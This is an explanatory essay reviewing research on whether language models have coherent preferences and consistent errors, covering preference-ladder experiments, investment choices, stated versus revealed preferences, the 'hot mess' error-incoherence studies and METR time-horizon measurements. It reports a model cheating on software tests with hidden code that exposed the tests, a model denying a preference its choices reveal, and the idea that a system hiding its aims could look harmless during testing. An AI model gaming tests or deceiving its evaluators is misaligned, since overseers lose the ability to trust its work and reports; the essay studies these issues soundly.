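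A low overall rate of cycles doesn't show that a model's preferences are coherent in every domain. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reused these outcomes in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) and counted 510 of them in 30 categories. If the categories were equal in size, each would contain 17 outcomes and 680 possible trios, which makes 20,400 trios across all 30 categories. The whole set has almost 22 million. Fewer than one random trio in a thousand would have all three outcomes in the same category, so a model could constantly contradict itself about religion without noticeably changing the overall rate.

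Nearly all the trios mix categories, so they do test whether a model's preferences are consistent across domains. But many trios are easy to rank consistently, because cycles are more likely among outcomes of similar value, and a random trio will often contain outcomes that differ widely in value. For example, the set includes a fall in global poverty, a gift of $10 and a devastating asteroid impact, and a model is unlikely to form a cycle among these three.

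### Always answering "A"

Some of the answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference when only "A" or "B" is allowed. They averaged the answers over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split. Averaging made the utility model better at predicting other choices, which supports their interpretation.

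GPT-4o seems to have had no settled preference between $3,000 and the car, but the example doesn't show whether it was indifferent or had a gap in its preferences. Testing that would require a small increase, to $3,100 for instance. Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum by $7,000, which could settle the choice in either case.

Averaging also removes an inconsistency that matters in practice. People who consult a model about a purchase usually ask only once, and the answer may depend on the order in which they list the options.

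### Ladders with seven rungs

Ajayi and colleagues doubt that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices shows much. They asked whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B.

To test this, the researchers turned some of the original outcomes into ladders, each with seven versions of one statement that differ in a single property. The original statement is the fourth rung, between three worse versions and three better ones. A hypothetical ladder about a town's tap water might run from barely drinkable to excellent. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote 146 ladders. The researchers revised 35 of them and had another model, GPT-5.5, audit the full set. 100 ladders remained after the audit.

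They compared every rung with the same 30 statements from other categories. Each comparison took 20 trials, ten with the options in each order, so each model answered about 420,000 questions. For each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, the results form a curve showing how often the model chose each rung over that statement. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of these curves that never fall from one rung to the next.

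The first two rows below adapt an example from Ajayi and colleagues, and the third is invented.

| Times the model chose the rung, out of 20, from lowest rung to highest | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15, 18 | Passes |
| 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15, 18 | Fails |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Passes |

In the second row, the whole curve fails because the fifth rung got one fewer answer than the fourth. In the third row, the model never chose the ladder statement, so its choices passed even though the improvements didn't affect them. Never choosing it can be reasonable, since better tap water may never outweigh preventing a war.

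A fall in the curve can reveal a cycle in a model's preferences. For example, a model might prefer rung 5 to rung 4, rung 4 to a statement about taxes, and the statement about taxes to rung 5. This is between-domain incoherence, because the model orders the rungs consistently but contradicts itself when it compares them with something outside the ladder. A low score on religion therefore shows that a model compares religious outcomes inconsistently with other outcomes, but its preferences about religion alone might still be consistent.

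### How often the curves fell

Ajayi and colleagues tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning mode on and off as two. On average, 59.5% of the curves never fell, with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97.3% of the time. The table gives some of the results and the number of ladders on which a model made no mistakes in direct comparisons.

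| Configuration | Curves that never fell | Direct comparisons correct | Ladders without a mistake, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 80.1% | 98.2% | 72 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, reasoning on | 74.0% | 94.2% | 20 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 58.6% | 99.4% | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 25.3% | 95.8% | 24 |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | Not measured | Not measured |

The model with the lowest score was trained only to predict text. Ajayi and colleagues scored it using the probabilities it gave to the two answers instead of counting its answers. Exact ties are very unlikely with this method, so a curve would fail if it fell even slightly. The model's score is probably not comparable with the others, the lowest of which is 25.3%.

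The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% is partly due to scoring. The first figure counts single choices, while the second counts whole six-step curves, which fail if any step is wrong. If each step had the same independent chance of going wrong, a score of 59.5% would mean that about 92% of the steps were right. The direct comparisons also score much lower under an all-or-nothing standard. Each ladder involved 42 questions, and the models answered all of them correctly on only 54% of the ladders.

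GPT-5.4 with reasoning on provides better evidence of incoherence between domains. It ordered 85 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, but 41% of its curves fell at some point. Most of those falls can't have happened because the model failed to recognise which rung was better.

Not every fall is a contradiction, though. A model that chooses rung 4 in 18 trials and rung 5 in 16 still prefers both to the comparison statement. The utility model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows such a fall even when rung 5 has a higher average value than rung 4. Suppose the comparison statement has an average value of 0 and rung 4 has an average of 1, both with a spread of 0.5. The language model will then choose rung 4 about 92% of the time. If rung 5 has an average of 1.2 but a spread of 1.2, the language model will choose it only about 82% of the time. Still, many of the falls probably do reverse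 a preference, because Ajayi and colleagues say that the models usually chose one option nearly always or nearly never.

The models responded to the improvements. In 77.2% of the curves, they had a statistically significant tendency to choose higher rungs more often. The researchers also fitted a simple model to 80% of the comparisons on each ladder and used it to predict the rest. Given one trial in which the language model had chosen the ladder statement and one in which it hadn't, the fitted model gave the first a higher probability 91.8% of the time on average. This fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled the rungs.

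These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a utility function can predict most of a model's choices even if many of the model's longer chains of comparisons contain a mistake.

### Religion, and life and species

The scores varied greatly between categories, even for the same model. For two of the twelve categories, the table gives the share of curves that never fell.

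| Configuration | Religion | Life and species |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 43% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 47% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 10% | 90% |
| Average of nine models, reasoning off | 40% | 68% |
| Average of seven models, reasoning on | 43% | 89% |

Ajayi and colleagues give conflicting figures for Opus 4.6 on religion with reasoning on. They report 47% in one passage and 39% in another that discusses religion and AI romance together. The only religion ladder produces 30 curves, so 47% is 14 curves, but no whole number of curves out of 30 rounds to 39%. The 39% may refer to AI romance, which has three ladders, since 35 out of 90 curves would be 39%.

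A single ladder is weak evidence about a whole domain, whichever figure is right. All 30 of its curves use the same seven sentences, so one confusing sentence can lower the score in every comparison where the choice is close. Turning reasoning on raised Opus's score from 43% to 47%, a difference of one curve.

The result for personal freedom is somewhat better supported because it comes from three ladders. The models averaged 38% there with reasoning off and 39% with reasoning on. Life and species has four ladders, so a model's score there is based on about 120 curves. For comparison, American politics has 29 ladders.

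The perfect score for life and species may also be easier to achieve than it seems, because flat curves pass. A statement about a very serious or very minor outcome might lose to, or beat, most of the 30 comparison statements at every rung, which would produce a flat curve. Ajayi and colleagues describe Opus's curves as notably flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of them showed a significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration, although Opus had the highest score for strict monotonicity. Its 100% may therefore include many curves in which the improvements made no difference.

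The hardest category varied by model. For example, Mistral Small did worst on personal freedom, where only 26% of its curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues take this to mean that no category is inherently difficult and that the differences might come from what each model learned in training.

### Would contested training data produce these contradictions?

Ajayi and colleagues favour the explanation that people who write about religion and personal freedom disagree about values, while there is less disagreement about life and species. A model that learned from all these people might reproduce their contradictions. They argue that noise alone would spread the failures evenly across the categories.

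But disagreement alone doesn't make a curve fall. Suppose half the authors in the training text would choose a religious statement over some alternative from rung 3 upwards, and the other half only from rung 6 upwards. A model that reproduced both groups equally would choose the statement 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100% of the time at rungs 1 to 7. This curve never falls because every author agrees that a higher rung is at least as good. The same is true of any average, in fixed proportions, of curves that never fall.

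The curve can fall only if the proportions change from one rung to the next. This could happen if the wording of each rung affects whose views the model reproduces, as in Dragonevskiy's example of Anna and Ben, in which a predictor gave opposite answers in formal and casual styles. If rung 5 sounded like the more reluctant authors and the model gave them 80% of the weight, it would choose that rung only 20% of the time. Contested training data could then cause incoherence, but only in a model that is sensitive to wording. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest that each comparison might trigger a different response to surface features of the question.

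Researchers could separate these possibilities by wording each rung in many ways and averaging the results. This should remove most of the falls caused by wording and leave those caused by the model's values.

Faulty ladders are another possible explanation. In one part of the audit, GPT-5.5 judged whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones, and since only 9 had passed, at least 91 of the final 100 ladders were inconclusive on this test.

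That is less damaging than it sounds, because the standard for passing was very strict. The researchers asked for at least eight favourable verdicts out of ten on every step, but their significance test in effect required nine. If each verdict had a 90% chance of being favourable, a six-step ladder would pass only about 16% of the time. All 100 ladders passed another part of the audit, in which GPT-5.5 had to put the seven rungs in exactly the intended order. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring rungs may still be too similar for models to tell apart.

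The selection also makes it harder to apply the contested-data explanation to religion. The researchers removed statements about growth in the number of Muslims, Hindus or Jews because neither growth nor decline was clearly better. That left one ladder, which GPT-5.5 ordered perfectly. People may disagree about how important its subject is, but they probably disagree less about which rung is better.

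Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but it also wrote the ladders, and it might find its own distinctions between rungs easier to follow than other models do. This wouldn't explain why Opus did so much better on some categories than on others, though.

Together, the results make it likely that a model's choices are more coherent in some domains than in others. They don't establish that religion is one of the less coherent domains, and they don't yet show whether incoherent choices come from contradictory values or from sensitivity to wording.

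### Size and reasoning

Ajayi and colleagues didn't find that larger models were reliably more coherent. The table gives the share of each model's curves that never fell, for the six models they tested both ways.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
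| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model scored highest whether reasoning was on or off. Two small models without a reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Ministral with 3 billion, scored 60.0% and 58.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they didn't test this.

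The ladder experiment may conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' findings on model size than it appears to. Their smallest model had half a billion parameters, while the smallest in the ladder experiment had 3 billion. Coherence could improve a lot among very small models and then level off. Mazeika and colleagues also measured preference cycles among random outcomes, and a larger model could form fewer of these and still be inconsistent about the finely graded outcomes in the ladder experiment.

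Turning reasoning on helped five of the six models, with the largest gain for GPT-5.4 Nano, but it made GLM-4.5 Hybrid worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning because the researchers also changed the wording of the question. With reasoning on, they also limited the GPT-5.4 models to between 150 and 200 tokens of output and the others to 3,000.

Reasoning helped least in the categories where the models already scored lowest. GPT-5.4 gained 34 percentage points on life and species but only 3 on religion, and GPT-5.4 Mini gained 28 points on global politics but only 7 on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues infer that reasoning gives a model better access to values it already has but doesn't create order where it is missing. The results by category fit this inference, but the results by model count against it, since Nano had the lowest score of the six and gained the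 most. A model may therefore keep contradicting itself in one domain even when reasoning makes it much more consistent elsewhere.

### Choosing between investments

Models have more coherent preferences when the options are described by a few numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

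For the seven models with public weights, the researchers could read the score the model gave each letter before choosing. The difference between two scores shows how strongly the model favours one option. For most tests of the other five models, the researchers inferred this from repeated answers.

The researchers presented investments in both orders and corrected for position before testing most of the axioms. After this correction, every model always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk. When a model preferred one investment to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third in more than 95% of cases, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which did so in 85.7%.

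A simple utility function described many of these choices well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

Here μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures the model's risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The estimated β was 0.0031 for Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters and 0.0114 for Ministral 3. An investment with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 15% has a value of about 7.1 at Qwen's β and 4.7 at Ministral's. An investment with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30% has a value of about 8.8 at Qwen's β and 0.1 at Ministral's. Qwen should therefore choose the second, riskier investment, and Ministral should choose the first. Both choices are coherent, but a customer would get different advice from the two models.

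This function explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in how strongly the models with public weights favoured one investment over the other. It fit some of the other models less well, especially Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

The models did much worse when the researchers changed features that shouldn't matter. In one test, both options were the same investment, so a model without a position bias would choose each letter half the time. Buchanan and Foster scored this as

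1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)),

which is 1 when the two letters are equally likely and 0 when the model always picks the same one. Three models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored 0.000. The highest score was 0.836, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

In another test, the researchers added a third investment that was worse than both of the others on return and on risk. It should have made no difference to the choice between the first two. The score for this test was

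2 / (1 + k),

where k is the factor by which the odds between the first two options changed. Llama's average of 0.920 corresponds to a change of about 17%. The average for Gemma 4, a model from Google, was 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15.

A model can score high on these two tests without having good judgement, because an agent that made every choice by coin toss would get a perfect score on both. Llama responded to differences in return and risk only about a fortieth as strongly as Gemma 4, which may partly explain why labels and extra options affected it so little.

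A large change in the odds that a model chooses an option may not change its choice. If the odds that it chooses an investment fall from 10,000:1 to 700:1, it will still nearly always choose it. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences isn't, so irrelevant details matter mainly when two options are close in value.

This is strong evidence of coherent preferences in one narrow domain. Buchanan and Foster point out that people's attitudes to risk vary across domains, and that the risk preferences they estimated may not describe a model's choices elsewhere. A model could therefore treat risk differently when choosing investments than when choosing medical treatments.

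Options that differ only in numbers may be easier to rank than options described in words. Ajayi and colleagues dropped 17 statements about receiving sums of money, from $1 to $100 million, because they differed only in amount. If the researchers had kept these statements, the models' average score might well have been higher.

### What models choose and what they say about it

A model's choices can follow a pattern that differs from its own explanation of them. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four models choices between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, rated low, medium or high. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most.

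For each model and subject, Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate a weight for each attribute. An attribute's contribution to a choice is

weight × (level in option A − level in option B).

Suppose efficacy has a hypothetical weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.5. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, efficacy contributes 1.2 in favour of A and safety contributes 1.0 against it. The weights predict that the model will choose A because of efficacy. If it chooses A but says that safety mattered most, its explanation doesn't match the pattern in its choices.

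The researchers then tested the weights on 100 new problems for each subject. They tested each model with and without extended thinking, and the table gives the averages.

| Subject | Choices the weights predicted | Explanations that matched the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% |
| Policies | 83.2% | 69.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% |
| All three | 80.4% | 61.0% |

The problems had the same underlying structure in all three subjects, so the difference between 69.7% and 55.9% probably comes from the subject or the attribute names. Individual models varied more between subjects. Without extended thinking, GPT-5 Nano's explanations matched its weights in 55.4% of policy cases and 36.8% of software cases.

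The explanations weren't arbitrary. When Freedman and Toni replaced one of the drug attributes with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, models almost never named it as the most important. A mismatch between an explanation and the weights also doesn't prove that the explanation was wrong, because the weights failed to predict about a fifth of the choices. And naming the second most important attribute is a small mistake when the top two contribute almost equally.

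Freedman and Toni mention several other studies with similar results. Gu and colleagues (2025) found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal. Rozen and colleagues (2025) found that whether a model's values look consistent depends strongly on how researchers ask about them.

Mazeika and colleagues describe a more disturbing mismatch. They asked GPT-4o to choose between outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve of the form

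U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

where N is the number of lives, and then found the numbers at which two countries' curves gave the same utility. By this measure, GPT-4o treated one life in Japan as worth about ten in the United States. They report that the model may deny such a preference if someone asks about it directly.

A single utility function can value lives in different countries differently, so these exchange rates may be coherent even though most people would find them objectionable. The inconsistency is between the model's choices and its denial. The researchers also left out goods whose curves fitted badly, so the exchange rates cover only goods for which the model's choices were orderly enough to calculate a rate.

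A model's longer answers may also differ from its forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and compared the answers with the utilities estimated from pairwise choices. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is far more often than chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the models still named a lower-ranked option in a sizeable share of answers.

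The estimated utilities were more stable when only the form or setting of the question changed. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they stayed much the same across seven languages, with typing errors, and with labels other than "A" and "B". They also changed little when Mazeika and colleagues asked the question after a long record of unrelated software work. But the model still had to answer with a letter, so this doesn't show whether it applies the same preferences when writing software.

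## Do models become more coherent as they become more capable?

Mazeika and colleagues found fewer preference cycles in larger language models, but Ajayi and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably more consistent. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had suggested in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) that coherence might decline as intelligence grows. He was thinking partly of people, who seem to be the smartest creatures but keep changing their goals and sabotaging their own plans.

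### Ranking animals, people, companies and machines

To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 in all. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of them what he expected to find.

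One group ranked living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The coherence group had to consider how well a single fixed utility function explains each entry's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entry avoids being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". In all three categories, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Machine-learning models also ranked as far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

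Sohl-Dickstein calls this survey a pilot experiment. The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question in different ways. If coherence means having one simple goal, a thermostat scores well and a person with several unrelated interests scores badly, even if that person's preferences are consistent. Sohl-Dickstein also points out that people may struggle to tell what a clever animal is trying to do. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but look less so because we understand fewer of its actions. The survey is therefore better evidence of how six scientists use the word "coherent" than of how coherence changes with intelligence.

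### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these impressions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the colleagues. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error.

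Consider a question with two options, and write each answer as a pair of numbers, with 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the other. If the model picks the right option with probability q, then

bias² = 2(1 − q)² and variance = 2q(1 − q).

These add up to 2(1 − q), so the error-incoherence on that question is q. The table applies the formula to three invented models that each answer ten such questions ten times.

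| Model | Wrong answers, out of 100 | Total bias² | Total variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always wrong on the same question | 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| B: wrong one time in ten on every question | 10 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| C: wrong six times in ten on every question | 60 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 40% |

Models A and B are equally accurate, but A's errors come from a fixed misconception and B's from occasional lapses. Model C makes six times as many mistakes as B but has lower error-incoherence, because C usually gives the wrong answer and B rarely does.

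Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on the logarithms of probabilities, and report that the different versions gave similar results. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family. These models all date from 2025 and are now well behind the best ones. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question.

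### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

The clearest result is that variance made up a larger share of the error when a model's attempt was longer. Hägele and colleagues found this when they sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, and also in software repairs that took more actions.

The rise in error-incoherence on harder tasks is an empirical finding about these models and tasks, though not a very surprising one. One reader thought it was obvious, since everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but mistakes can be systematic, and in model C a higher error rate went with lower error-incoherence.

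Hard questions also tend to take longer, so the researchers tried to separate length from difficulty by dividing the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

Another critic replied that the questions themselves might explain this. Perhaps a short, plausible argument leads to only one wrong answer to a physics problem, while longer arguments could lead to any of three wrong answers. Any reasoner who tried both kinds of argument would then make more varied mistakes in the longer attempts. The experiment can't distinguish this effect from a model becoming less coherent as it reasons.

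However, instructing models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So length alone may not cause the inconsistency, and an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is already having difficulty.

Averaging several answers reduces error-incoherence more predictably. If bias² is 0.2 and variance is 0.8, averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 0.2, which lowers error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini. The method is less useful for an agent that acts in the world, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be averaged.

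### Larger models on easy and hard questions

Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. Their remaining errors were more consistent on the easiest questions but less consistent on the hardest, though the researchers describe the trend on the hardest questions as noisy.

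A larger model can have less total error but higher error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if bias² falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance falls from 0.4 to 0.3, total error halves, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%.

The most detailed criticism came from RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026). RobertM argues that the researchers emphasised the exceptions, and that in most comparisons larger models were about as consistent in their errors as smaller ones, or more so. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. The essay originally made the stronger claim that coherence rose with size in almost every experiment, but RobertM withdrew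 that claim after a commenter listed counterexamples.

A clearer increase appeared in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, which here is a procedure for walking down to the lowest point of a surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. During training, a network learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position. In the test, it made 2,048 steps using its own predictions, so an early mistake affected everything after it.

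As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the minimum, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

RobertM objects that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability. They got stuck partway down, which doesn't show that they were pursuing a different goal. The networks also always took the step they considered most likely, so their variance came from differences between starting points, whereas a language model can give different answers to the same question. The experiment shows that two kinds of error can shrink at different rates, but it gives little evidence about how a capable system with a wrong goal would behave.

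### What the measure leaves out

A model that hardly ever fails can have an error-incoherence close to 100%. If model B were wrong only once in a thousand attempts at each question, its score would be 99.9%. RobertM asks why anyone should find such a score reassuring, and points out that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

A commenter on RobertM's essay added that random behaviour is sometimes the best policy. A good rock-paper-scissors player picks each move a third of the time, since an opponent can exploit any predictable pattern. If a tester marked one move as correct, half of this player's "error" would be variance.

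The measure also requires a right answer, which preferences usually don't have. If the purchasing program repeated its medical cycle exactly every time, its variance would be zero despite the cycle. An accountant with perfectly coherent values and shaky arithmetic might get an incoherence score near 100%. The safety questions come closest to testing preferences. On one about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time. Hägele and colleagues chose this as an extreme example, and it doesn't show whether the model had contradictory preferences, was indifferent, or had a gap in its preferences.

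Another critic distinguishes three causes of inconsistent failures. A model may lose track of something it read thousands of words earlier, never look up a fact it needs, or have all the relevant information but weigh it badly. Only the last is a fault in the model's values. The critic suggests repeating failed attempts, first with the forgotten information placed just before the decision, and then with an invitation to look for more. Failures that persisted after both changes would probably come from values. The critic expects few to persist, but hasn't run the test.

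A commenter who defended the research connected it to values more indirectly. If training gives a highly capable system the wrong objective, the system should usually fail in a consistent way, because it can identify the action that best serves that objective. Researchers have seen something like this in a video game, where an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin. If the failures of advanced systems vary a lot, that is some evidence that they are not competently pursuing a wrong objective. The commenter called the evidence "extremely weak" but thought it pointed in a clear direction.

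RobertM replies that a system hiding its aims could also give varied, harmless-looking answers during a test. This is a serious problem for any extrapolation to advanced systems, because the tests measure only the consistency of the answers a model gives.

### How the researchers responded

One of the researchers replied under the essay and agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They distinguished this property from how rarely a model makes errors and from whether errors within a single attempt resemble one another. They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions.

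The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the result about longer tasks their most robust finding. They also note that needing a well-defined target limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives.

The conclusions about risk have changed less. The paper still predicts that advanced systems will probably fail on complex tasks in ways that don't correspond to any stable goal. The experiments support this for 2025 models answering questions and repairing software, but they don't establish it for much more capable systems or for situations where a model could gain by deceiving its testers.

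### Longer tasks

Some commenters found declining coherence hard to reconcile with the fact that AI agents can now work on much longer projects than they could a few years ago. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50% time horizon.

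The first four figures below come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | The confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours |
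| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | The result depends on how METR scores cheating |

METR doesn't consider either figure for GPT-5.6 Sol a reliable measure of what the model can do. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would later have to pass.

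In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. Models designed new evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

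The exact horizons of the latest models are therefore uncertain, but the growth from minutes to many hours is too large for these problems to explain. This growth also doesn't contradict the results on error-incoherence. A time horizon measures how often a model succeeds, while error-incoherence measures how much of its error is random, so a newer model can fail much less often even if a larger share of its remaining errors is random.

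### What a long task requires

The longer a task is, the more reliable each step has to be. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing is pⁿ. To finish half the time, an agent needs a failure rate per step of at most about 0.7% in a task of 100 steps, and about 0.07% in a task of 1,000 steps.

The agent can also find and fix its mistakes. If it catches nine out of ten in time, it can make ten times as many and still finish equally often. To catch mistakes, it has to remember its goal and compare its work so far with the plan. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

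Finishing long tasks therefore requires an agent to be coherent in the sense of keeping to a plan, but not to value things consistently across tasks, because whoever sets each task also supplies the goal. The program with two prices for a day of illness could spend a month building a faultless appointment system for the medical department, and another month redesigning the safety training, without having to compare the two prices.

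METR's original tasks were particularly unlikely to reveal such a conflict. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences METR acknowledged between these tasks and real work. A computer scores every task, which reduces the need for value judgements, and few tasks involve using a limited resource efficiently. Yet conflicts between domains do the most harm when the domains compete for something scarce. A better test would give an agent a single budget for several departments, let it run them for a simulated year, and check whether moving money between them would have better achieved the agent's assigned goals.

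The newer tasks require more judgement, but a model can judge philosophical arguments badly and still apply the same values to all of them. METR (2026) says that its September summary for Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties.

### Coordinating more and coordinating well

Part of the disagreement arises because people use "coherence" to mean two different things, which a commenter on RobertM's essay proposed calling absolute and relative coherence. Absolute coherence is the ability to make many parts or actions work together. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could if slightly rearranged.

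The commenter's example is Google, which is far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees but probably less coherent in the relative sense. In an invented example, a village clinic has the staff to treat 100 patients a week and treats 95. A national health service could treat 1,000,000 but treats 700,000, because its departments duplicate tests and lose one another's records. The service coordinates far more work than the clinic, but it achieves only 70% of what it could, compared with the clinic's 95%.

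Sohl-Dickstein makes a similar point in his list of caveats. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability grows fast enough, the agent becomes more effective even while that fraction falls.

Learning new things can lower relative coherence directly. The same commenter imagines a student who learns a textbook's theorems well enough to solve its exercises, without seeing how they connect with any other mathematics. The student can now do more, but has more knowledge that doesn't fit together. Something similar may happen with values. An agent that works in 2 domains has one pair that could conflict, while an agent that works in 20 has 190. Unless something compares the domains as the agent learns, its opportunities for contradiction grow faster than its range of skills.

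A more capable agent might be better at finding these contradictions, but it might also have better uses for its time. Another commenter suggests that an intelligent agent could limit the damage from its incoherence, rather than remove it, and spend its effort on its projects. Bales similarly argues that removing incoherence has drawbacks. The commenter makes an exception for agents with very ambitious, open-ended goals, which would gain more from becoming coherent early because they would benefit for longer.

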